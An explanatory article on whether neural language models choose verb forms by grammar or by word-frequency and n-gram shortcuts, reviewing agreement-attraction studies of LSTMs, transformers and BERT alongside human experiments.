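# Word Frequency and N-gram Shortcuts versus Grammar in Neural Language Models

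## Word statistics, agreement and how a wrong verb can win

In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb must be "are" because the subject, "keys", is plural. But the word directly before the verb is "cabinet", and "is" follows "cabinet" more often than "are" does. "Is" is also more common overall. Someone who chose the verb using only the preceding word, or only word frequency, would therefore wrongly choose "is".

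Neural language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, learn by predicting words in very large amounts of text. Frequent words and word sequences are often good predictions, but sometimes they are ungrammatical. Researchers have studied this conflict mostly through English subject-verb agreement, where the rule is easy to state and the right answer is seldom in dispute. The networks now mostly get agreement right. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 studies and found median accuracies above 85% in every agreement category of BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. The remaining errors still need explaining, as does the larger number that models make early in training.

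### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "so long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and very little to "wasn't". Models predict tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, but most common English words are one token each. Some models, such as Google's BERT, predict a hidden word instead of the next one, using the text on both sides of it.

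Language models are trained to reduce surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. A word with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 (in natural logarithms, as throughout), and a word with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. The training algorithm computes the surprisal of each next word in the text and adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, slightly in the direction that lowers the average. Nobody labels the subjects and verbs or marks any sentence as ungrammatical, so a model that leans towards "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" is penalized only through the surprisal of the single word "are".

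Most of the experiments use one of two network designs. A recurrent network processes text one word at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory. At each step it combines the new word with the previous hidden state. Jurafsky and Martin explain that this state can in principle hold information from the start of the text. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network with gates that control what the memory keeps and drops. To favour "are" in the cabinet sentence, an LSTM has to keep the plural number of "keys" in its memory while it processes "to the cabinet".

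A transformer has no running memory of this sort. Its attention heads score the current position against each earlier one, turn the scores into weights that sum to one, and use them to take a weighted sum of information from those positions. The position at "cabinet", from which the model predicts the verb, can therefore draw on "keys" directly. Whether it does so depends on the parameters learned in training.

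### Counting words and word sequences

The simplest language models only count, and their arithmetic gives the vocabulary for everything a neural network might be doing instead of grammar. The unigram probability of a word w is its share of all the words in the training text:

P(w) = C(w) / N

where C(w) is the number of times w occurs and N is the length of the text in words. A bigram is a sequence of two adjacent words, and the bigram probability of w after the word v is

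P(w | v) = C(v w) / C(v)

the number of times v stands directly before w, divided by all occurrences of v. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work this out on 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant information system. "I" occurs 2,533 times there and "i want" 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "i" is 827 / 2,533, or about 0.33. An n-gram model extends the same division to longer sequences: it predicts a word from the n−1 words before it, so a 5-gram model uses four.

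Counts quickly become scarce as sequences get longer. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words and a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows some 844 million possible bigrams, nearly all of which never occur. The usual way to handle a sequence with a count of zero is to back off to a shorter one. If the sequence of five words has no count, the model uses the last four, then the last three, and so on down to the single word. A proper version also lowers the estimates for the longer sequences so that the probabilities still sum to one. Another method is interpolation, which always takes a weighted average of the unigram, bigram and longer estimates, and which the textbook's newest n-gram chapter presents as more common.

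When an n-gram model backs off, it drops the most distant word first. At the gap in "The keys to the cabinet ___", a 5-gram model's context is "keys to the cabinet", which includes the subject. But that exact string followed by a verb is rare, and when the model has no count for it, it drops "keys" and uses only "to the cabinet".

### Agreement, attractors and minimal pairs

English third-person present-tense verbs agree in number with the head of their subject. The head of "the keys to the cabinet" is "keys", so the verb is "are". Any number of words can come between the head and the verb. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) give an example from Wikipedia that begins "The building on the far right that's quite old and run down is". So no n-gram model with a fixed n can cover every case of the rule.

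An attractor is a noun, other than the subject, whose number differs from the subject's. It usually stands between the subject and the verb, as "cabinet" does. In "The roses in the vase by the chairs are red", "vase" is an attractor but "chairs" is not, because "chairs" is plural like "roses". Agreement attraction is the tendency to make the verb match the attractor. People also do this in speech and writing, and psychologists studied it long before anyone tested a neural network for it.

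The standard test uses a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one point, only one of which is grammatical. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. According to *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a benchmark that extends the method to many languages, Linzen and colleagues introduced it for language models. They took real sentences from Wikipedia and compared the probabilities of the original verb and its other form, such as P(are) and P(is). Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, built about 350,000 pairs from templates, which gave them control over the words and enough examples of rare constructions.

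Accuracy is the share of pairs that the model passes, and random guessing gives 50%. In the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues, 68% of the subjects are singular, so a rule of always choosing the singular verb would score 68% without using any grammar. Marvin and Linzen included every combination of singular and plural nouns in equal numbers, which brings the always-singular rule back to 50%. On a balanced test, a score well below 50% means that something is steering the model towards the wrong form, since a model that guessed at random would score near 50%.

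In their tests, a 5-gram model trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia scored 79% on pairs such as "The author laughs" and "The author laugh". Many of the noun-verb combinations never occurred in the training text, so for those the model backed off to unigrams and gave the higher probability to whichever verb form was more frequent. On a balanced test, that choice is right exactly half the time, because the model picks the same form after "the author" and "the authors". If the model was always right on the combinations it had counts for, 79% implies that it had usable counts for about 58% of all the combinations. When a phrase or clause separated the subject from the verb, its accuracy was 50%.

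There are two ways to score a pair, and they can disagree. One compares the probabilities of the two verb forms, given the words before them. The other compares the probabilities of the two complete sentences, each the product of the probabilities of its words. In the cabinet sentence, the words before the verb are identical and cancel out, so the whole-sentence comparison adds only the verb's effect on the probability of the words that follow, "on the table". Comparing only the verbs is the cleaner test for agreement.

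Comparing the probabilities of only the differing word fails for rules other than agreement. "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical and "Most students have ever lived here" is not, because "ever" needs a negation before it. The sentences differ at the first word, but the violation appears only at "ever", so Marvin and Linzen compared the probabilities of whole sentences throughout. Those probabilities also reflect word statistics unrelated to the rule. The 5-gram model passed only 6% of these pairs, apparently because "most students" is a more frequent bigram than "no students".

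The choice of verbs in a test can also inflate a model's score. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a model that, after "The keys to the cabinet", correctly prefers "are" to "is" but wrongly prefers "exists" to "exist". The model scores 1.0 if the test uses only the verb "be", and 0.5 if it weights both verbs equally. A third measure, the share of probability that falls on correct forms of either verb, gives 0.7.

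A later test used around a thousand verbs per model instead of the few hand-picked verbs of earlier tests. On the BLiMP agreement sentences, the score of one version of BERT fell from 0.90 to 0.73, and in general the models did worst on verbs to which they gave little probability in that context. For models that use only the preceding words, part of the drop may be an artefact of the test. "The officer experience" looks like an agreement error, but "experience" could be a noun, as in "The officer experience is overwhelming". This ambiguity disappears when a phrase separates the subject from the verb.

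Nonce sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless, like Noam Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", remove a different confound, the familiarity of word pairs. Wei and Garrette (2021), in *Evaluating Syntactic Abilities of Language Models*, give the example that "dogs run" is much more common than "dogs runs", so a model can pass that pair from memory, whereas "dogs publish" and "dogs publishes" are both very rare. Nonce sentences do not remove the effect of single-word frequency, since "publish" may still be more common than "publishes" whatever the subject.

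### The cabinet sentence in numbers

Suppose a training text of a million words with the following counts, all of them invented.

| | "is" | "are" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the whole text | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 |
| Directly after "cabinet" (200 occurrences) | 40 | 5 | 8 |

The bigram probabilities after "cabinet" are 40/200 = 0.2 for "is" and 5/200 = 0.025 for "are". The odds are eight to one for the wrong verb. Part of that has nothing to do with cabinets, since "is" is twice as frequent everywhere. What "cabinet" adds is the remaining factor of four: it stands before 4 in every 1,000 uses of "is" but before only 1 in every 1,000 uses of "are". On a logarithmic scale the factors become a sum:

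ln 2 (frequency) + ln 4 (previous word) = ln 8 ≈ 2.08

This log-odds value equals the surprisal of "are" minus that of "is" (3.69 − 1.61 = 2.08). For "are" to be more likely, the evidence from "keys" has to outweigh it. If a plural subject favours "are" by twenty to one, it adds −ln 20, or about −3.00, to the log-odds. The total is then −0.92, which makes "are" 2.5 times as likely as "is". If it favours "are" by only five to one, the total is +0.47 and "is" is still more likely.

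With "The key to the cabinets", the statistics partly cancel out, because "is" is more common than "are" but a plural noun just before the verb favours "are". On these numbers, a model influenced by word statistics should have more trouble with a plural subject and a singular attractor than with the reverse.

The sum is a teaching device, not a finding about networks. It treats the three pieces of evidence as independent, but a neural network need not represent them separately or add them up.

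### Three routes to the wrong verb

A wrong "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" can come about in several ways, and the output looks the same in each case.

Frequency alone may cause an agreement error, with the model choosing the more common verb form whatever the subject. This favours the singular for "be" but the plural for many other verbs, because English also uses the plural form as the infinitive and after words like "will" and "can" ("to love", "will love"), which makes "love" much more common than "loves". Wei and Garrette report that BERT tends towards the wrong form when that form was much more frequent in training. Verbs that are rare in both forms are a separate problem. In a test of simple agreement by Marvin and Linzen, an LSTM was right every time on "is" and "are" but only 60% of the time on "swims". Marvin and Linzen suspected that the model had learned less firmly whether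 infrequent verbs were singular or plural.

The previous word may produce the wrong verb, because the model picks the form that usually follows "cabinet". This is the bigram shortcut, and a longer n-gram such as "to the cabinet" works in the same way. The shortcut doesn't depend on which noun is the subject, or even on whether the previous word is a noun.

Or the model may track the wrong noun. It then applies something like the agreement rule, but makes the verb match "cabinet" because it has in effect treated "cabinet" as the subject. This error can occur even if that noun and verb never appeared side by side in the training data.

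The table gives the verb form that each route favours in sentences from Linzen and colleagues and from Marvin and Linzen.

| Words before the verb | Correct form | More frequent form | Usual form after the previous word | Form that matches the wrong noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | is | is |
| The length of the forewings | is | is | are | are |
| The roses in the vase by the chairs | are | is | are | is (with "vase") |
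| The farmer that the parents | love | love | love | loves (with "farmer") |

"The keys to the cabinet" cannot show why a model wrongly chooses "is", because word frequency, the bigram "cabinet is" and a mistake about the subject all favour that verb. "The length of the forewings" rules out frequency as the cause of an error, because the more frequent verb, "is", is also the correct one. A wrong "are" might still come from the bigram "forewings are" or from a mistake about the subject, because the attractor, "forewings", comes immediately before the verb.

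Bigram shortcuts and attraction to the wrong noun lead to different errors once the attractor is no longer directly before the verb. After "The roses in the vase by the chairs", the previous word favours the correct "are", so only a model that relied on "vase" would err (leaving word frequency aside). In "The farmer that the parents love", the wrong noun, "farmer", is at the start of the sentence and the true subject of "love" is directly before it, so a bigram shortcut does no harm. In other sentences the previous word has no number of its own. In "The landmarks this article lists here are", for example, the bigram counts after "here" may favour either form, regardless of "article".

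Even results on the separated sentences need careful interpretation. A model that always made the verb agree with the most recent noun would pass the sentence about the roses, because "chairs" is plural, so one correct answer there is weak evidence that the model found the subject.

### Why training rewards the shortcuts

Most verbs stand close to their subjects, so shortcuts usually give the right verb form in ordinary text. Linzen and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural from only the preceding nouns, in order. It was wrong in only 4.2% to 4.5% of cases, depending on which nouns it received, so around 95% of agreement in Wikipedia can be predicted without knowledge of sentence structure. Unlike an ordinary language model, this network was trained directly on verb number, so the figure measures how easy agreement is to predict in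 this text, not how well a language model predicts it.

Local word statistics greatly reduce a language model's average surprisal. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of average surprisal, so lower is better. Jurafsky and Martin report perplexities of 962 for unigrams, 170 for bigrams and 109 for trigrams (three-word sequences), for models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on 1.5 million more. Using the previous word therefore lowers average surprisal by about 1.73 nats per word, and using the word before that lowers it by another 0.44.

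Attraction errors add little to the average loss by comparison. If, again with invented numbers, one word in 500 is a verb after an attractor, and a shortcut adds 2 units of surprisal each time, the loss rises by 0.004 per word. Training that minimizes average loss will first pick up the patterns that are easy to learn and reduce the loss a lot, and for a while learning the agreement rule would reduce it only slightly.

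Marvin and Linzen argue that a good perplexity score mainly reflects familiar word combinations and meaning, because most words are predictable from their local context. They cite a comparison in which a transformer had slightly better perplexity than an LSTM but made three times as many errors on difficult agreement sentences. In their own experiment, however, the three models ranked the same way on both measures.

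Learning the agreement rule reduces prediction loss only slightly, but training can continue to make that reduction after the easier gains are gone. Linzen and colleagues concluded in 2016 that next-word prediction was not enough to teach agreement across attractors. Later work softened that conclusion. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review by Tal Linzen and Marco Baroni, describes LSTMs trained only on next-word prediction that reached high agreement accuracy on Wikipedia sentences in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. LSTMs still did poorly on some constructions that are rare in ordinary text, such as "The farmer that the parents love swims", because getting the verb right in rare constructions reduces the training loss least.

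## How nouns between subject and verb mislead networks and people

Attractors are uncommon in ordinary text. In 2016 Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences. Only about one in six had any noun between the subject and the verb, and not all of those nouns were attractors. Researchers therefore began to score sentences with attractors separately.

### Training on verb number and training on words

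Linzen and colleagues first tested an LSTM under the most favourable conditions, training it only to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. The LSTM had 50 memory units and read each sentence up to the verb, and a classifier made the prediction from its final state. The network was wrong on only 0.83% of new sentences.

When no noun came between subject and verb, errors hardly rose even with 15 words between them. With a singular subject, the error rate was 0.4% with no intervening noun, 0.7% when the last intervening noun was singular and 6.5% when it was plural. With a plural subject, it was 1% with no intervening noun, 1.4% when the last one was plural and 5.4% when it was singular. Errors also grew with the number of attractors (intervening nouns that differ in number from the subject), from 4.1% with one to 17.6% with four. A network that received only the nouns was wrong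 up to 84% of the time with four attractors, so the full network must have used the other words to identify the relevant noun. With a single attractor inside a relative clause, the full network's error rate was 9.9% if a word such as "that" introduced the clause and 25% if that word was omitted, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

An LSTM of the same size that learned only to predict the next word chose the wrong verb form in 6.78% of sentences, eight times as often. On a sample of sentences with one attractor it was wrong 32.6% of the time, and on the hardest sentences it did worse than chance. A Google language model with about a billion parameters, trained on a billion words, did hardly better and was wrong 28.5% of the time with one attractor. With four attractors it did worse than always choosing the singular.

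The error rates do not show how the attractors misled the models, but a few of the number-trained network's mistakes offer a hint. It chose a plural verb after "The ship that the player drives", which contains no plural noun. But "drives" can be a plural noun in other sentences, and here it comes directly before the missing verb. The network made the same mistake after "the area where the lander lands". The word just before the verb probably caused both errors, either because the network followed a word-pair pattern or because it took that word for the subject.

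### Nonce sentences in four languages

The language models tested in 2016 did poorly partly because of how they had been trained. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, trained LSTMs on 90 million words of Wikipedia for each language, trying 68 settings per language. Their English model was trained only to predict the next word, yet on the Wikipedia attractor sentences it made far fewer errors than Google's model and came close to the network trained on verb number. They did not establish which difference in training was responsible.

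Gulordava and colleagues were more interested in another weakness of the 2016 test. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model can choose "bark" without using grammar, because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. So they took sentences with at least three words between the two agreeing words from English, Italian, Hebrew and Russian collections, and made nine nonce versions of each by replacing every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The table gives the percentage of correct choices between the singular and plural forms of the last word.

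| Language and sentences | More frequent form | 5-gram model | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, original | 65.9 | 63.4 | 81.0 |
| English, nonce | 42.5 | 43.4 | 74.1 |
| Italian, original | 54.6 | 63.9 | 92.1 |
| Italian, nonce | 54.1 | 52.8 | 85.5 |
| Hebrew, original | 67.8 | 72.1 | 94.7 |
| Hebrew, nonce | 63.1 | 61.7 | 80.8 |
| Russian, original | 60.2 | 73.5 | 96.1 |
| Russian, nonce | 54.0 | 56.8 | 88.8 |

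On nonce sentences, the 5-gram model scored about the same as always choosing the more frequent form. That strategy scored below 50% in English, so the more frequent form was wrong slightly more often than right. The LSTM's score of 74.1% therefore cannot come from the frequency of single words or of particular word pairs.

A network's accuracy on nonce sentences could still come partly from local patterns over kinds of words, such as a plural noun followed by a plural verb. Gulordava and colleagues tested this with an LSTM that saw only five words at a time. On nonce sentences it scored 58.2% in English, but its 78.0% in Italian and 85.7% in Russian were not far below the unrestricted LSTM's scores. Some Italian constructions contain nearer clues. In "un film inutile ma almeno festivo e giovanile" ("a useless but at least festive and youthful film"), the adjective "festivo" is singular like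 "inutile" and much closer to the last word.

The English result is the weakest of the four because it rests on only 41 original sentences and two constructions that moved in opposite directions. Where an embedded clause separated subject and verb, accuracy fell from 89.6% on original sentences to 68.7% on nonce ones. On pairs of verbs joined by a conjunction, it rose from 67.5% to 82.5%, apparently because the original sentences were ambiguous. For example, "need" could be a noun in "if you have any questions or need". This gain partly offset the 21-point loss on subject-verb agreement, where familiar words had evidently been helping the model, so overall accuracy fell by only seven points.

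People also do worse on nonsense sentences. Italian speakers who chose between the two forms online were right on 94.5% of the original sentences and 88.4% of the nonce ones, two to three points above the LSTM each time. Some of the answers counted as errors for both people and the model were grammatical. For "orto di regolamenti davvero pedonale/i", roughly "orchard of truly pedestrian rules", both made "pedestrian" plural to match "rules".

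### Constructed pairs and the n-gram warning

Marvin and Linzen trained the same type of LSTM on the same English text, but tested it on their template sentences. They also asked people online to pick the more acceptable sentence in each pair. The percentages below are for subject-verb agreement.

| Position of the verb, with an example | 5-gram model | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to its subject: "The author laughs" | 79 | 94 | 96 |
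| After a prepositional phrase: "The farmer near the parents smiles" | 50 | 57 | 85 |
| After a subject relative clause: "The officers that love the skater smile" | 50 | 56 | 88 |
| After an object relative clause: "The farmer that the parents love swims" | 50 | 50 | 85 |
| Inside an object relative clause: "The farmer that the parents love" | 50 | 84 | 78 |

The LSTM was much weaker here than in the nonce test. Marvin and Linzen suggest that their templates produced harder sentences than Gulordava and colleagues could find in a small collection of real ones. A word-by-word analysis of the object relative clauses showed that the LSTM usually gave the grammatical verb the higher probability, so scoring whole sentences may also have lowered the results.

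The 5-gram model scored 50% on most of these agreement constructions, so local word sequences are not enough to identify the correct sentence. When an n-gram model scores above 50% on a rule that spans more words than its window covers, something other than the rule must distinguish the two sentences. This happened with "ever" after a relative clause. "No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous" is grammatical, and "The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous" is not. The 5-gram model picked the grammatical sentence in such pairs 60% of the time, because "that the" is more common than "that no". A neural network could do well for the same reason, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that it has learned the rule. On the simpler "ever" pairs, where word statistics favour the wrong sentence, the LSTM scored only 40%.

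### How people come to make these errors

Psychologists found agreement attraction in people by playing them the start of a sentence and asking them to repeat and complete it. *Agreement attraction in comprehension* (Wagers, Lau and Phillips, 2009) reviews that work and gives an example adapted from a remark by Ronald Reagan: "The sheer weight of all these figures make them harder to understand." Across studies, people wrongly use a plural verb about 13% of the time after beginnings such as "The key to the cabinets", but wrongly use a singular verb only about 3% of the time after beginnings such as "The keys to the cabinet".

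A common explanation for this singular-plural asymmetry is that plural nouns carry a mark and singular nouns don't, so a singular attractor has no mark to pass on. Word frequency predicts the reverse asymmetry for the verb "be", as in the invented counts for the cabinet sentence.

Proximity to the verb doesn't explain the human errors either. In phrases such as "The inscription on the door of the toilets", the middle noun causes more errors than the one next to the verb. People also make about as many errors in questions such as "Are the helicopter for the flights safe?", where the attractor comes after the verb, as they do in statements.

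Wagers and colleagues distinguish two kinds of theory. In one, the attractor's plural number spreads through the phrase and corrupts the subject's number before the reader reaches the verb. In the other, the reader stores the subject correctly but sometimes retrieves the wrong noun from memory at the verb. Their reading experiments support the second. The plural "drivers" reduced how much readers slowed down at the error in "The drivers who the runner wave to each morning", even though "drivers" is outside the subject "the runner" and its number has no obvious way to spread there. A plural attractor also made ungrammatical sentences easier to read without making grammatical ones harder, which would be odd if the subject's number were already corrupt.

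*Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (Turk and Neu, 2026) describes step by step how a reader retrieves a noun to match the verb. In "the key to the cabinets", the reader stores "key" as singular and in subject position, and "cabinets" as plural and inside a prepositional phrase. The singular "key" leads the reader to expect a singular verb, so "is" needs no repair. If the verb is "are", the reader searches memory for a plural noun in subject position. No noun fits completely, but "cabinets" fits in part, so the search sometimes returns it, much as a network can track the wrong noun.

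### Which noun does the misleading

Sentences with object relative clauses help separate the previous-word explanation from the wrong-noun one because they contain two verbs. In "The authors that the minister likes laugh", the subject of "likes" comes directly before it, while "minister" comes between "laugh" and its subject, "authors". Marvin and Linzen report accuracy for each combination of nouns.

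| Nouns | "laughs/laugh": LSTM | "laughs/laugh": people | "likes/like": LSTM | "likes/like": people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| author, minister | 83 | 96 | 73 | 94 |
| author, ministers | 51 | 90 | 91 | 72 |
| authors, minister | 18 | 77 | 81 | 73 |
| authors, ministers | 50 | 80 | 87 | 76 |

For "laugh", an attractor lowered the LSTM's score by 32 points whether the subject was singular or plural. A plural subject by itself lowered it by about 33 points, so the network was also heavily biased towards singular verbs. The frequency of the verb forms is a doubtful explanation for this bias, since the plural form "laugh" is also the infinitive. The higher frequency of singular subjects may explain it better.

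For "likes", the LSTM showed no attraction and did slightly better when the distant noun differed in number from the subject. People did worse in that case. A plural "authors" at the start of the sentence lowered their accuracy on the verb after "the minister" from 94% to 73%. Marvin and Linzen conclude that interference in the network depends on how near the noun is, while people confuse two nouns that are both subjects. The result fits the previous-word explanation, but a network that made the verb agree with the most recent noun would behave the same way.

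Results differ for networks trained directly on verb number. Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, tested 384 people and LSTMs of two sizes on the same sentence beginnings. People and networks both made more errors when there was an attractor, and more with singular subjects than with plural ones. People made slightly fewer errors when the attractor was inside a relative clause ("The demo tape that promoted the rock singers") than inside a prepositional phrase ("The demo tape from the popular rock singers"), but the networks made many more, up to 30% for the smaller ones.

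A second experiment separated the effects of nearness and structure with sentences such as "The bird that ate the worms near the trees". "Worms" misled people, but "trees" made no significant difference. "Trees" did not mislead the networks either when it was the only plural noun after the subject, even though it stood directly before the verb. A previous-word shortcut would have produced "are" there. When both nouns were plural, the networks' errors rose further, which did not happen with people.

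Linzen and Leonard traced the networks' errors to a rule of thumb that relative clauses are short. After "The lion that the tigers", the next verb should be plural. As they lengthened the clause to "The lion that the extremely hungry tigers", the networks increasingly chose a singular verb to match "lion", although "tigers" came right before the verb. This is good evidence that the networks tracked the wrong noun, since the previous word favoured the correct answer. However, these networks learned from verbs labelled as singular or plural, not by predicting words, so they had less reason to learn which particular words follow each other.

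In *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All Agreement Attraction Effects* (2020), Arehalli and Linzen tested LSTMs trained on word prediction against six human experiments and reproduced the critical result in three. Their longer 2024 study, *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, adds GPT-2, a transformer. One of the six experiments used sentence beginnings with two possible attractors, such as "The threat to the presidents of the company". "Presidents", which is closer to the verb in the structure of the sentence, misleads people more. The LSTMs were misled more by "company", the noun next to the verb, whose effect on the choice of verb was nearly three times as large (0.79 against 0.29 in the regression). GPT-2 matched the human pattern, with 0.41 for the structurally closer noun and 0.10 for the adjacent one.

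A pure word-pair shortcut would ignore the earlier noun, so even the LSTMs must have used something more. They were still far worse than people overall, often choosing the wrong verb more than half the time after an attractor. In the comparable experiment, people's error rates stayed under 15% in every condition, and GPT-2's ranged from 1.2% to 7.7%.

The singular-plural asymmetry is further evidence against simple frequency as an explanation. Arehalli and Linzen tested the models only on forms of "be", for which frequency favours the singular, but both the LSTMs and GPT-2 made more attraction errors towards the plural. LSTMs trained on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal* alone showed no asymmetry, so the pattern seems to depend on the training text. Linzen and Leonard also found the asymmetry in their networks, and they suggest that the greater frequency of singular nouns could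 produce it without a built-in notion of a plural mark.

Some of the networks' apparent similarities to people may still come from the word just before the verb. Turk and Neu measured GPT-2's surprisal at a wrong plural verb after "The statue in the elves' garden" and "The statue in the elves' gardens". The plural "gardens" lowered surprisal by 2.0, while changing "elf's" to "elves'" before "gardens" lowered it by only 0.54. People show a similar difference, and the usual explanation is that "gardens" could be the subject of another sentence but the possessive "elves'" could not. However, "gardens" is also the word directly before the verb, which may explain the difference in GPT-2.

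Their German items distinguish between the two possibilities. The last noun is the plural "Demonstrationen" (demonstrations) in both versions, and only the article changes, from "die", which can also mark a subject, to "den", which cannot. People make more errors with "die". In a German GPT-2, the attractor's effect was almost the same with either article (0.60 and 0.66), as expected if the model responds mainly to the noun before the verb. This does not explain the English drop of 0.54, because the word before the verb was "gardens" in both versions.

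*Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* (Lasri, Seminck and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT and 270 people on meaningful and nonsensical versions of nine sentence types from Marvin and Linzen. Both did worse on nonsense, and the sentence types that were hard for people were broadly hard for BERT. BERT's accuracy generally fell more than people's where there was an attractor. People's accuracy also fell a lot on constructions such as "The author that the mechanics like", where the subject is directly before the verb and BERT could use the local context. This agrees with the LSTM results for the same construction. The attractor in these materials often comes right before the verb, so BERT's larger losses could come either from relying on adjacent words or from failing to track the subject.

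### Eleven transformers and human reading times

Most of these comparisons used one or two models. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) tested eleven transformers from four families, with 124 million to 4 billion parameters, on sentences for which Wagers and colleagues had measured reading times. People read surprising words more slowly, so the paper compared the human reading times with the models' surprisal at the verb, measured in bits. Each additional bit means the model gave the verb half the probability.

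The first set had the form "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed". Averaged over the models, a plural "posters" lowered the surprisal of the wrong "were" by 2.4 bits, which makes it about five times as probable. When the subject was plural and the verb wrongly singular, a singular noun between them lowered the verb's surprisal by only about 0.4 bits. People show only the first effect. Every version has "unsurprisingly" directly before the verb, so a word-pair shortcut cannot explain the 2.4-bit drop. Memorization of a longer sequence is also an unlikely explanation, since "posters unsurprisingly were" must be extremely rare. The transformers' errors here look like attraction to the wrong noun.

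The second set used relative clauses such as "The marines who the officer want to promote", where the distracting noun comes first and the true subject is next to the verb. Human readers show the same pattern as before. Most of the models, though not the multilingual XGLM family, also assigned lower surprisal to the wrong "want" after "marines" than after "marine". Otherwise, the models' results differed from those of people and from each other.

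Ten of the eleven models gave a correct plural verb after "officers" lower surprisal when the first noun was the singular "marine" than when it was "marines". Neither explanation predicts this, because the previous word is "officers" in both cases, and a model that wrongly tracked "marine" should give the plural verb higher surprisal. Larger models did not match people more closely. Google's Gemma-3 models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, deviated most from people, and the GPT models deviated least.

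Von der Malsburg and Padó also raise the possibility that transformers show attraction only because people's agreement errors are in their training text. A network could then learn, from word statistics alone, to make mistakes that in people come from memory. Testing this would require analyzing the training data, which they leave to future work.

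## BERT retrained with controlled verb frequencies

*Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (Wei, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of verb frequency by changing how often verbs appeared in BERT's training text and retraining the model. Changing the text and retraining is the surest way to find out what a model has learned from it. Earlier evidence was only correlational. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM did much better on "is" than on "swims", but those two verbs differ in much more than frequency.

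Part of BERT's original training text, a collection of books, is no longer publicly available, so Wei and colleagues trained their own versions on Wikipedia alone (2.3 billion tokens). Their BERT did nearly as well as Google's on standard tests of language understanding. Training it themselves also let them add any verb to the vocabulary as a single token. The test requires each verb form to be a single token because it hides one token and compares the two forms in its place.

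### Three hypotheses and what they predict

An ideal rule-follower always labels nouns and verbs correctly as singular or plural and chooses the verb whose label matches the subject's, no matter how often it has read the words.

A model that memorizes word pairs works like a lookup table of how often each verb form occurred with each noun, with no grammatical labels. If "section" and "adds" never occurred together in training, the table has no entry for them and the model can only guess.

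A noisy rule-follower has the right rule but sometimes mislabels words. It might label "run" as singular and so prefer "the dog run". It should do well on new combinations of familiar words and badly on words that were rare in its training data.

| | Nouns and verbs never seen together | Effect of word frequency | Cause of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal rule-follower | No worse than familiar pairs | None | No errors |
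| Memorizer of word pairs | Guesses | Strong | Missing or misleading counts |
| Noisy rule-follower | Nearly as good as familiar pairs | More errors on rare words | Wrong number for subject or verb |

Wei and colleagues treated the ideal rule-follower and the memorizer as theoretical extremes and expected BERT to be some mixture of the two. The noisy rule-follower is one specific mixture. Its "noise" includes mislabelled words and sentences in which the model picks the wrong noun as the subject. This may make the hypothesis too flexible, because researchers can attribute any error to noise unless they measure the noise separately.

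### The test sentences

The natural test used 23,298 Wikipedia sentences from Linzen and colleagues' 2016 collection. For the nonce test, Wei and colleagues took 56 real sentences, removed the subject and the verb, and filled the gaps with every combination of 200 nouns and 336 verbs, in singular and plural. This gave 7.5 million sentences, such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect".

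They had examined 600 real sentences to find those 56. They rejected 381 because something other than the subject, such as the word "two" or another verb, showed whether the verb should be singular or plural. So a model can often get a natural sentence right without finding the subject, and BERT has more chances to do this than most models because it also uses the words after the verb. The nonce sentences are the better test of agreement. One of the researchers took the test on 154 of them and got 153 right.

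### Errors on familiar and unfamiliar pairs

BERT chose the wrong verb form in 3.2% of the natural sentences and 16.8% of the nonce ones. The table splits the errors (in percent) by whether the subject and verb had ever occurred in the same training sentence, and compares BERT with two simple lookup rules.

| | Natural, seen | Natural, unseen | Nonce, seen | Nonce, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more frequent verb form | 39.1 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
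| Choose the more frequent noun-verb pair | 22.9 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| BERT | 3.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.6 |

(The overall 3.2% on natural sentences ought to lie between 3.3% and 8.8%. The paper doesn't explain the small discrepancy.)

On noun-verb pairs that never occurred together in training, BERT's error rate is 8.8% in natural sentences and 17.6% in nonce ones, while the pair-counting rule performs at chance. A model that had only memorized pairs could not do this well. BERT does make slightly more errors on unseen pairs than on seen ones, which an ideal rule-follower would not. This gap may be due to word frequency rather than the pairings themselves, since a noun and verb that never occur together in 2.3 billion tokens are probably rarer words.

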